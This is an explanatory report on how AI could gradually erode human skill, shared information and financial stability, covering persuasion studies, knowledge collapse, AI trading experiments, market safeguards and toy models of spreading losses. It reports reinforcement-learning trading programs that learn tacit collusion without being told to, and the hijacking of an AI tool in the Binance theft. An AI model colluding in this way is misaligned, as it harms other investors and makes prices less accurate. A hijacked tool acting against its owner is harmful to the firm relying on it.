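A limit on each person does little if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers. The limit may still have helped, since submissions might have risen faster without it. The doubling doesn't prove that research has become less reliable, because AI also helps good scientists write papers. But if moderators have twice as many papers and the same number of hours, they can spend only half as much time on each paper, and are more likely to miss a bad one or delay a good one.

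This corrective feedback came quickly but was too weak, at least in its first month. AI could also help moderators screen submissions. That would save time, but a model that helped write the papers might approve its own mistakes when judging them.

### Which danger has the best support

The strongest evidence that AI directly affects people comes from studies of persuasion. Randomized experiments with tens of thousands of participants in several countries found that conversations with AI caused large changes in opinion, some of which lasted at least a month. It is uncertain how often people have such conversations outside experiments.

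Wrong answers are common and easy to document, but the British trials suggest that people who use chatbots for political information learn about as much as people who search the web. The case for harm is strongest where the facts are local and change often. Even then, people can usually correct an error before the deadline if the answer links to an official page.

There is the least evidence for lasting damage to the production of knowledge. ChatGPT reduced public activity on one important website and arXiv's moderators are under strain, but collapse remains theoretical. This danger still matters most to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, because a society relies on public knowledge and competent reviewers to find and fix its other mistakes.

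### Repairing shared information

A fairly simple way to remedy errors about voting is to make the assistant answer from a trusted source. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, those who used the guide rated it accurate and unbiased. They also chose candidates whose policies were closer to their own preferences than a comparison group did. Users' ratings are a poor test of accuracy, but the better match with their preferences suggests a gain in human agency.

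The chatbot in the University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project uses information from local election officials. A randomised trial of it in Montgomery County, Maryland, covered the November 2026 election and should help show whether such a tool improves people's understanding and trust.

Persuasion is harder to regulate because a persuasive answer may be entirely true. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* proposes that companies adopt policies on elections and voting advice and submit to independent audits. Auditors could ask an assistant the same political questions from many accounts and check whether it consistently favoured one side. They would need to repeat the test after each update, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness and by more than 12 percentage points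 in accuracy.

As a remedy for knowledge collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less precise. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent limit on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi call the idea politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government telling doctors to use a worse diagnostic tool for the sake of future medicine. The limit would also be difficult to set, because nobody knows what level of accuracy causes collapse, and the best limit may be close to it. In the model, the best accuracy is more than 80% of that level for a very large, well-connected society where people's effort responds strongly to incentives.

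A better option in the same model is to make it easier for people to pool what they learn, which raises welfare and makes collapse less likely without limiting AI. For example, after helping a programmer fix an unusual bug, an AI assistant could ask her permission to post the solution publicly once she has confirmed that it works. She would still get her private answer, and the next person with the same bug could find the solution without asking an AI system.

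## Does AI make financial markets more fragile?

In a financial market, thousands of traders can react to the same information within seconds, and every sale changes the price the others see. Markets amplified shocks this way long before anyone used AI. AI could make the problem worse, as it does in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, if it leads more traders to sell at once or leaves fewer willing to buy. But AI could also make prices more accurate and panics rarer.

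### How a market amplifies a shock

A small loss often forces investors who use borrowed money to make large sales. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million to hold $100 million in bonds. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 10% of its holdings. If bond prices fall by 2%, the bonds are worth $98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $8 million. That supports only $80 million in bonds, so the fund has to sell $18 million worth.

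If those sales push the price down by another 1%, the remaining bonds are worth $79.2 million, the fund's own money drops to $7.2 million, and it has to sell another $7.2 million of them. Other funds that hold the same bonds also lose money and may have to sell. Economists call this feedback loop a liquidity spiral.

How far the price falls depends on who is willing to buy. On an ordinary day, market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell, take the other side of most trades. They earn a little on each trade and don't want to hold much. When prices move fast, they may lower the price they offer or stop buying. A sale that would normally move the price by a tenth of a percent may then move it by several percent.

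All of this happened within minutes in the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. On an afternoon when investors were already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that track the stock market. The program matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

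In 14 seconds, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up holding only about 200 more. The market looked busy but had almost no real buyers. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below its previous close, and a few shares traded at a penny. Then an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most shares were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock.

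Researchers still argue about how much the selling program contributed. But it and most of the other programs involved followed their instructions, and these programs were far simpler than today's AI.

### Ten funds and one model

The most common worry about AI in markets is correlated behaviour, in which many traders make the same move at once because they use the same model or data. Suppose each of ten funds has a 10% chance of selling $1 billion of shares on a given day. On average, they sell $1 billion a day in total, however they decide. But the probability that all ten sell on the same day is one in ten billion if they decide independently, and one in ten if they all follow one model.

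| How the funds decide | Days with no sales | Days with sales above $3 billion | Chance that all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 1.3% | One in ten billion |
| Two independent models, five funds each | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| One model | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The market with one model is the quietest on most days. A supervisor who watched it for five days would have a 59% chance of seeing no sales, and might then conclude that AI had calmed the market.

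The number of AI suppliers a market needs depends on how much selling buyers can absorb. If they can absorb $6 billion a day, adding a second model cuts the share of days when selling exceeds that limit from 10% to 1%. If they can absorb only $3 billion, a second model makes overloads more frequent, because either model's clients can overwhelm buyers on their own, although the typical overload is smaller.

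Real funds are less alike than these. They hold different assets and give their models different instructions, so the same model might lead one fund to sell and another to buy. A Federal Reserve staff paper, as described by the Canadian trade publication Investment Executive, found that language models' economic choices are easy to alter. Firms could therefore make their systems differ, but firms that all instruct their systems to maximise profit may still end up with similar strategies.

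### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify volatility, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Later that year, two economists in the Federal Reserve system published an experiment whose results suggested the opposite.

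In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 study by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, either white for good news or blue for bad. They traded one after another and could see all earlier trades. Traders were herding if they ignored their own signal and followed the majority.

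Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, while the professionals did so in 46% and 51%. The models disregarded their signals altogether in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models traded regardless of the signal, they went against the crowd.

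This is partly because the models overlooked useful evidence. In one round, four sales in a row had helped push the price down to 15.52. Two AI traders chose to buy even if their own signal was bad, because a bad signal alone implied a value of 30. They ignored what the four sales suggested about other traders' signals.

A firm seeking profits would try to correct this. After Hansen and Lee told the models in which situations theory favoured herding, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version of the game, up from zero. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Off-the-shelf models may therefore be a poor guide to the models a trading firm would use.

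The models also made mistakes when the signals had unfamiliar meanings. When red meant good news and green meant bad, they bought on bad news and sold on good news in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may not have this fault. But if many firms relied on the same model and it misread an unusual event, they would all make the same mistake at once.

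The experiment doesn't settle the problem of the ten funds, because each trader had a private signal. Funds that read the same news with the same model could all sell without copying one another. One round showed how buyers might also disappear without any herding. With the price at 30, every trader run by Claude 3.5 decided not to trade on a blue signal because the price exactly matched the model's estimate of the value, which left nobody to buy.

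Other simulations suggest that the mix of models matters. Hansen and Lee report that in the experiments in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), language models did not forecast prices in a strictly rational way, but their answers varied less than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six AI traders through fifty rounds of a simple asset market, found that behaviour varied widely between models. A market may keep much of its variety if its traders use many models, but could lose it if they all rely on one.

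None of this shows what AI traders would do in a panic. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that depends on AI systems following the crowd more when markets are under stress, and notes that no experiment has yet tested whether they do. The traders in Hansen and Lee's game also had no borrowed money, so none were forced to sell.

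### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also harm a market by trading too cautiously. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied investors who know something about an asset's true value. They profit by buying before the price reflects what they know, but each purchase pushes the price up. As a group, they make more money if they all buy cautiously, although each could gain by buying more than the others.

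Suppose two funds know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every thousand shares they buy adds $1 to the price they both pay. If each buys 3,000 shares, the price reaches $106 and each fund makes $18,000. If one buys 4,000 and the other 3,000, the larger buyer makes $20,000 and the smaller makes $15,000. If both buy 4,000, each makes $16,000. In an ordinary competitive market, both would end up buying 4,000.

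Dou and colleagues replaced the investors with programs that use reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to keep their profits above the competitive level.

They did this in two ways. In one, a program learns to respond to an unexpectedly large price movement by trading aggressively for a while. In the example, a fund that buys 4,000 shares gains an extra $2,000 that day. But if its rival then buys 4,000 a day for the next three days, the first fund can make at most $16,000 a day, which is $2,000 less than before. After enough trials, both programs learn that trading less aggressively is more profitable. They can learn this without any concept of a deal, using only a record of what happened after each kind of trade.

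The other way is through a shared mistake, which the online magazine Fair Observer calls "homogenized learning biases". Aggressive trades may pay well on average but sometimes lose money through bad luck. A program that has a few early losses stops making such trades, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. A program with early good luck keeps making them and corrects its overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and if all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious.

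In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, but the effect on prices is the same whatever we call it. The lack of an agreement also makes it harder for regulators to act, since competition law usually requires one for a violation.

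These results come from a simulated market and do not show that trading firms' programs collude in practice. They also have little to do with crashes. When the two funds hold back, the price stops at $106 instead of $108, so other investors learn less about the true value. This makes the market less fair and less accurate, but doesn't by itself force anyone to sell.

### Speed and shared suppliers

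Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly. In a bank run, for example, if depositors withdraw $25 million over three days, the central bank has time to examine the bank's loans and decide whether to lend. If software moves the same money in ten minutes, the bank may fail before that examination begins.

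The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned in November 2026 that autonomous systems could speed up the movement of deposits and investments. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that this could happen even if every system did what its owner intended. A savings app serves a customer well if it moves her money at the first sign of trouble at her bank, but a million such apps could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived.

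Firms that share a supplier can also fail together, even if they make different decisions. In its 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI, along with correlated trading, cyberattacks and poor control of models. UK Finance, a banking trade association, points out that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. For example, an AI company might be acting responsibly if it withdrew a faulty model for an afternoon, but its customers could all lose their risk checks during a market fall.

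The best figures on this dependence come from an October 2026 survey of 196 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

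Firms reported these figures themselves. The firms that answered also differed from those in earlier surveys, so the rise from 35% to 53% may partly reflect a change in the sample. Counting relationships also doesn't show how hard it would be to switch providers. A bank that can move its work to another cloud provider within an hour is much safer than one that would need a year.

### What regulators have seen so far

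Regulators have found that financial firms use AI widely but put few AI agents in charge of money. In the UK survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions used agents to support decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within set rules. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades within a year. The Financial Times reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a summary by 凤凰网.

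These figures cover only AI agents, not all automated trading. Simpler programs have executed trades for many years, and some investment funds already use AI to choose what to hold. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed ones took more than a year. Some AI-driven funds traded even more during the March 2020 turmoil. This might indicate herding, but people also sold heavily that month.

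Markets came under strain again in the autumn of 2026, as the share prices of AI companies swung widely and government borrowing costs rose. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found that some weaknesses in the system had amplified price movements. For example, hedge funds that had borrowed to buy French government bonds cut their positions, which contributed to the rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited, and the market for UK government bonds worked well.

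So the amplification that the Bank observed came from borrowed money and traders following similar strategies, neither of which requires AI. Its warnings about AI agents are forecasts of what could happen if firms gave them more authority. The committee considers their use in the most important financial functions still limited. The warnings are still reasonable, because regulators who waited for a crash caused by AI agents would be too late to prevent it.

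### False reports, theft and broken codes

AI can also harm markets from outside, through false information. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares lost more than $130 billion in value within minutes and regained it almost as quickly. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, coincided with a brief fall of about 0.3% in the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

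The hoax made without AI did more damage, probably because it came from a trusted account. Reporters could easily disprove both hoaxes by looking at the buildings. A forged recording of a bank's chief executive discussing hidden losses would take longer to check, and depositors might withdraw their money before then. Even a brief fall in prices can cause lasting losses if it forces a fund that has borrowed heavily to sell before prices recover.

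Cyberattacks can take money directly. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that American investigators blame North Korea. In November, Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the Binance tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the rest.

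If Segal is right, the theft is more evidence that AI gives thieves another way in than evidence that it makes them more skilful. A firm that lets an AI tool access its accounts has to protect the tool as carefully as the accounts.

More skilful cyberattacks are also a serious concern. After Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the company may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). But by July the Bank said it was unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, as teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* reported.

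On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks use cryptography to check who is sending a payment and to keep its details secret. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not name the affected algorithms. It said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

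Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), though OpenAI and Anthropic's findings reportedly did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The companies had good reason to withhold the details, which could help criminals. But withholding them also made it hard for investors to tell which assets were safe, and investors who can't tell may reasonably sell before finding out.

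中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026) notes that the Bank of England's November report had already called for the remedy, an orderly move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The danger depends largely on whether banks and exchanges finish that move before someone else finds and exploits the same weaknesses.

### Borrowing to build AI

In November, the Bank's most prominent warning about AI concerned the debt that technology companies are taking on to build data centres. This danger would exist even if people made every trade, and many earlier investment booms, including the railway boom, carried the same risk.

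The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice as much as the year before, and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion. This figure includes leases, promised purchases and guarantees as well as existing borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), so it is not the amount they would lose if AI disappointed investors.

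The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports strong sales, and its share price rises. But if the AI company never makes a profit, the chip maker loses both its investment and its best customer. Outsiders may miss the connection, particularly if a separate company owns the data centre and the guarantees behind it appear on no company's balance sheet.

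In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds amplified the swings by reducing their borrowing, but the damage did not spread far. The Bank fears that in a more severe fall, investors who had lost money on AI shares would also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no stake in AI.

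The two kinds of risk could still combine. If AI agents managed a large part of the world's investments when AI shares collapsed, they might all sell at once. A collapse could also bankrupt a supplier whose models banks rely on. For now, the risk from borrowing is much larger and better documented, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about how AI agents behave.

### How AI could make markets safer

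Human traders panic, follow fashions and make simple mistakes. The professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's experiment sold on good news or bought on bad in 3.4% of decisions in the first version of the game, whereas the AI traders never did so when the signals had neutral colours. Hansen and Lee conclude that more reliance on AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles. They also cite experiments by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced an asset close to its real value, though those models had all the information needed to calculate it.

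There is some evidence of better pricing in real markets. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 report examined how US share prices move when the Federal Reserve publishes the long, technical minutes of its meetings. Since 2017, the movement in the first 15 seconds has more often matched the direction of prices over the next 15 minutes. No person can read the minutes that fast, so software is probably helping prices reflect the news sooner. The same speed would be dangerous if the software misread the minutes.

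AI may also help with routine risk management. *From Prompts to Payments* describes a simulation in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash for payments and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. A trial by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used AI to look for signs of crime across a whole payment system. It "showed promise" but had limitations, according to Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real-time payment fraud*.

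Markets could gain these benefits and also become more fragile. AI could remove most of the small errors that people make every day but still cause a few very large falls, as in the example of the ten funds whose single model kept them quiet on nine days out of ten. Average results therefore can't show whether AI makes markets more fragile, and researchers need to study the worst days.

### Halts, tests and off switches

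The trading halt is the safeguard with the longest record. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because there were buyers who needed time to come back. Halts help less when investors need cash. In March 2020, US stock markets halted trading four times, for 15 minutes each, after falls of 7%, but shares kept falling until the Federal Reserve promised enormous bond purchases.

A halt can also make a fall worse if traders see it coming. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two days in the first week, and the authorities then suspended the rules. AI traders might anticipate a halt better than people do and sell sooner, so exchanges should test their rules against AI traders before such traders become common.

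Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that having a person approve everything an AI agent does was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is also studying "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch could stop a single malfunctioning agent. But if regulators turned off many agents while prices were falling, they would remove buyers as well as sellers, and funds might be unable to reduce their risks. A switch that let agents finish or cancel their trades in an orderly way would be safer than one that cut them off immediately.

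Stress tests deal with losses more than with speed. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2026 tests showed UK banks could withstand severe shocks and keep lending. This is strong evidence that a market fall would not quickly bring down the banks, but weaker evidence about hedge funds, some of which borrow very heavily, or about a failure that stopped several banks from making payments on the same morning. The Bank has started adding AI scenarios to its stress tests and cyber exercises, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

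Rules for suppliers have moved more slowly. The UK has a legal regime for overseeing suppliers that are critical to the financial system. In April 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year, Insurance Journal reported. The Financial Stability Board has since published 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, covering testing, management and responses to incidents. These practices can make each firm more careful, but firms still can't see how many of their rivals use the same model.

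The Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to try to fill this gap. The project simulates a market whose portfolio managers are AI agents. The researchers plan to look for the causes of correlated behaviour, see whether agents amplify a shock under stress, and test ways to prevent it. They could learn the most by giving the agents borrowed money and the same bad news, then varying how many of them share a model. If agents that shared one model sold together only slightly more often than agents using different models, the ten-fund example would be much less worrying.

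## Do losses spread from one area to another, and can they be reversed?

A society could probably cope with weaker skills, less reliable information or more fragile markets if it faced only one of these problems. The danger is much greater if each loss causes further losses in the other two areas. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how much greater the danger could be.

### A toy model of three areas

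Suppose human agency, shared information and market stability each have a shortfall, L, which is 0 when the area works as well as it can and 1 when nothing is left. Each year, AI adds d to the shortfall in every area, people repair a fraction r of it, and each of the other two areas adds c times its own shortfall. If the three areas start out equal, the shortfall in each changes at this rate:

dL/dt = d − (r − 2c)L

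As long as r is larger than 2c, the shortfall L settles at d / (r − 2c), where repair balances new damage. If d is 0.02, r is 0.10 and nothing spreads between areas (c = 0), L settles at 0.20. If c is 0.03, L settles at 0.50, although AI does no more direct damage. If c is 0.04, L climbs towards 1, and if c is 0.05 or more, L never settles.

Suppose also that a shock larger than 1 − L causes collapse. A society with no spread would survive a shock of 0.6, because its limit is 0.8, but a society with c at 0.03 would not, because its limit has dropped to 0.5. Starting from no losses, the second society would take about 40 years to become vulnerable to such a shock, and its people might feel safe for most of that time.

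Spread also affects whether losses fade once AI stops doing new damage. The shortfall would then halve in about 7 years if c were 0 and in about 17 years if c were 0.03, but it would keep growing if c were above 0.05.

### Repair and spread

People who expect harms to accumulate and people who expect societies to adapt disagree largely about the values of r and c. With c held at 0.03, if people respond to the losses with more repair and r rises to 0.16, L settles at 0.20, the same level as if nothing spread. If r instead falls to 0.08 because the officials and journalists who do the repairs have lost their skills or jobs, L climbs to 1.

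The strikes and protests that Jedlička expects would raise r if they succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the voters, workers and officials who make corrections, which would lower r. They also expect companies to turn economic power into political and cultural influence, which would raise c. Kasirzadeh thinks c is high because economic, political and military systems are closely connected. Nobody has measured r or c for any society.

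Neither number is likely to stay constant. A loss in one area can also prompt repairs in another, as when voters demand stricter rules after a financial crisis. In that case, c would be negative for that pair of areas. The toy model leaves this out and puts three very different things on one scale. It shows what the argument depends on, but not how close any real society is to a limit.

### A model of skill and dependence

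Published models mostly cover a single area in more detail. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, study what happens to people's skill as AI improves. They let skill, H, and the share of tasks people delegate, D, run from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on. The small number ε makes it possible to relearn even with no skill left. The second term is forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them are delegating.

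Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability, K, where 1 means that AI matches a human expert. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. The drop was steepest near 0.85. A slightly better AI leads people to delegate more, which erodes their skill and gives them more reason to delegate.

Real AI has already passed this level, if test scores are a fair measure. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 on Park and colleagues' average of tests in general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. No general collapse of skill has followed, but this doesn't refute the model, because a step in the simulation doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. Test scores may also overstate what AI can do at work.

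### What the threshold rests on

Park and colleagues took the forgetting rates from fairly weak data in four studies: Bastani's school experiment, the Polish colonoscopy study, research on satellite navigation and spatial memory, and a study of airline pilots. They calculated each rate from a single measured decline, so the equation was bound to fit. AI may not have caused the decline in the Polish study. In the pilot study, 38% of the pilots failed basic tasks, which Park and colleagues treated as a 38% loss of average skill.

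They also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation matched the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But schools changed in many other ways over those years, and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT.

The simulations that produced the threshold used assumed values for learning, forgetting, social pressure and the share of tasks AI can do. Changing these one at a time moved the threshold only between about 0.82 and 0.92. The starting point matters more. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. When Park and colleagues instead started people at 0.95 with 2% delegated, skill stayed near its maximum even when K was well above 0.85. So the threshold depends on how skilled and independent people are when capable AI arrives, as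 well as on the AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports only the rates of decay.

Their claim that recovery would be extremely slow is weaker still. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but they give recovery times of about 78 steps in one analysis and 2,000 in another. Solving their equation with their baseline values gives about 92 steps to go from no skill to half of full skill if everyone stops using AI. With the same values, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 69 steps when people delegate everything, and takes about as long to climb back to 0.8 once they stop. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because AI remains better than they are, so they have no reason to stop delegating.

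Requiring people to practise can help. With K at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. A benefit from practice is plausible, and the US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots sometimes fly by hand. But people with a skill of 0.305 have still lost most of their original skill, and even doing 40% of tasks unaided raised final skill only to 0.528.

### A model in which AI can also help

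Park and colleagues' equation has no term for people learning from AI, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) includes one. It models fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they build up through learning. Each ability supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken those connections.

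In one version, AI speeds up the loss of reasoning by a proportion n but also increases how much knowledge reasoning produces by a proportion p. If p is smaller than n, knowledge and reasoning both decline. If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge grows while reasoning declines. If p is above 1.89n, both grow, because the extra knowledge helps reasoning more than AI directly harms it. For example, a student whose AI tutor makes her a little lazier might still become a better thinker if she learns enough from it.

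In all three of these outcomes, people's abilities settle at a new stable level, but the model also has unstable regimes. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge too much, the stable level disappears and both knowledge and reasoning keep falling. This can happen only if AI's effect at full strength would be at least 1.23 times what is needed to cancel that contribution. Another combination of effects makes the two abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. But reasoning scores in that cycle never exceed 43 on a scale where the average person scores 100, so the cycle is probably just a mathematical curiosity.

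Very little in this model comes from data. Jolakoski and colleagues chose baseline values, which they call illustrative, to resemble ordinary ageing. Between the ages of 20 and 60, reasoning falls from 100 to 88 and knowledge rises from 100 to 105. They took AI's current capability from published test scores. They assumed, and varied, the four numbers that describe how AI affects thinking and so determine which regime people end up in. Estimating those numbers would require a study that followed people's thinking over several years of AI use, and the researchers know of none.

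### Evidence that losses spread

Neither model covers all three areas, so evidence about c must come from elsewhere. In the table, "observed" means someone has recorded the effect in an experiment or in ordinary life, "plausible" means similar effects occur without AI, and "hypothetical" means the case rests on reasoning or scenarios.

| Direction of spread | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agency to information | Observed | People who turn to AI contribute less to public websites |
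| Information to markets | Observed, but brief | False reports have moved share prices |
| Information to agency | Observed in individual cases | Some chatbot users acted on false beliefs |
| Markets to agency | Plausible | Recessions leave workers less able to refuse bad terms |
| Markets to information | Plausible | Recessions cut the income of news organisations |
| Agency to markets | Hypothetical | Investors who defer to the same AI might all sell at once |

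The decline of Stack Overflow is the clearest case of reliance on AI reducing shared information. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI's advice could then get worse, because AI draws on the same shrinking public knowledge. This would harm people who relied on the advice, but it might also lead them to start learning for themselves again, which would counteract the decline.

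A loss of skill could also make people easier to fool. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or AI-generated. An AI system discussed each item with them and argued for the right answer, which improved their accuracy by 21% on average. After these discussions, they judged new items alone, and did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than in the first session. The decline was mainly in spotting fakes.

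This is the closest anyone has come to showing that help with information weakens people's own ability to judge it. The result fits the skill experiments described earlier. It also qualifies Costello's encouraging result, because an AI system can correct one false belief without teaching people to recognise the next. The evidence is thin, though. Each unaided test had only four new items, and the 15.3% figure compares people with their own earlier results, so boredom or harder pictures might explain part of the drop. Rani and colleagues also didn't test whether participants went on to spread more false stories, which would damage everyone else's information.

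False information has reached markets very quickly. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). It then spread through Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including those of the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. Share prices recovered as soon as people learned it was a hoax.

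An openly hypothetical story can also have this effect. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published an essay, clearly labelled as a scenario, about the economic damage AI might do. Fortune (2026) reported that it risked turning into fact as investors shared it on their phones. Investors were already nervous because software companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value after Anthropic released new capabilities for Claude. The essay plausibly made some of them sell, but they also had real news to react to.

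All of these effects run in one direction. For losses to build up as they do in the toy model, a loss of information would have to damage markets, for example, and the damaged markets would have to weaken information further. Nobody has observed AI cause a complete loop of this kind. Kasirzadeh describes several, but only in a hypothetical scenario set in 2040.

### Warning signs

Even without measuring r and c, researchers might be able to tell that a society was approaching a limit. Many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances when they are near a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for it in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), and Park and colleagues suggest watching for it in the skills of people who depend on AI. Recovery also slows in the toy model, where repairing half of a loss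 takes 7 years when c is 0, 17 years when c is 0.03, and 69 years when c is 0.045.

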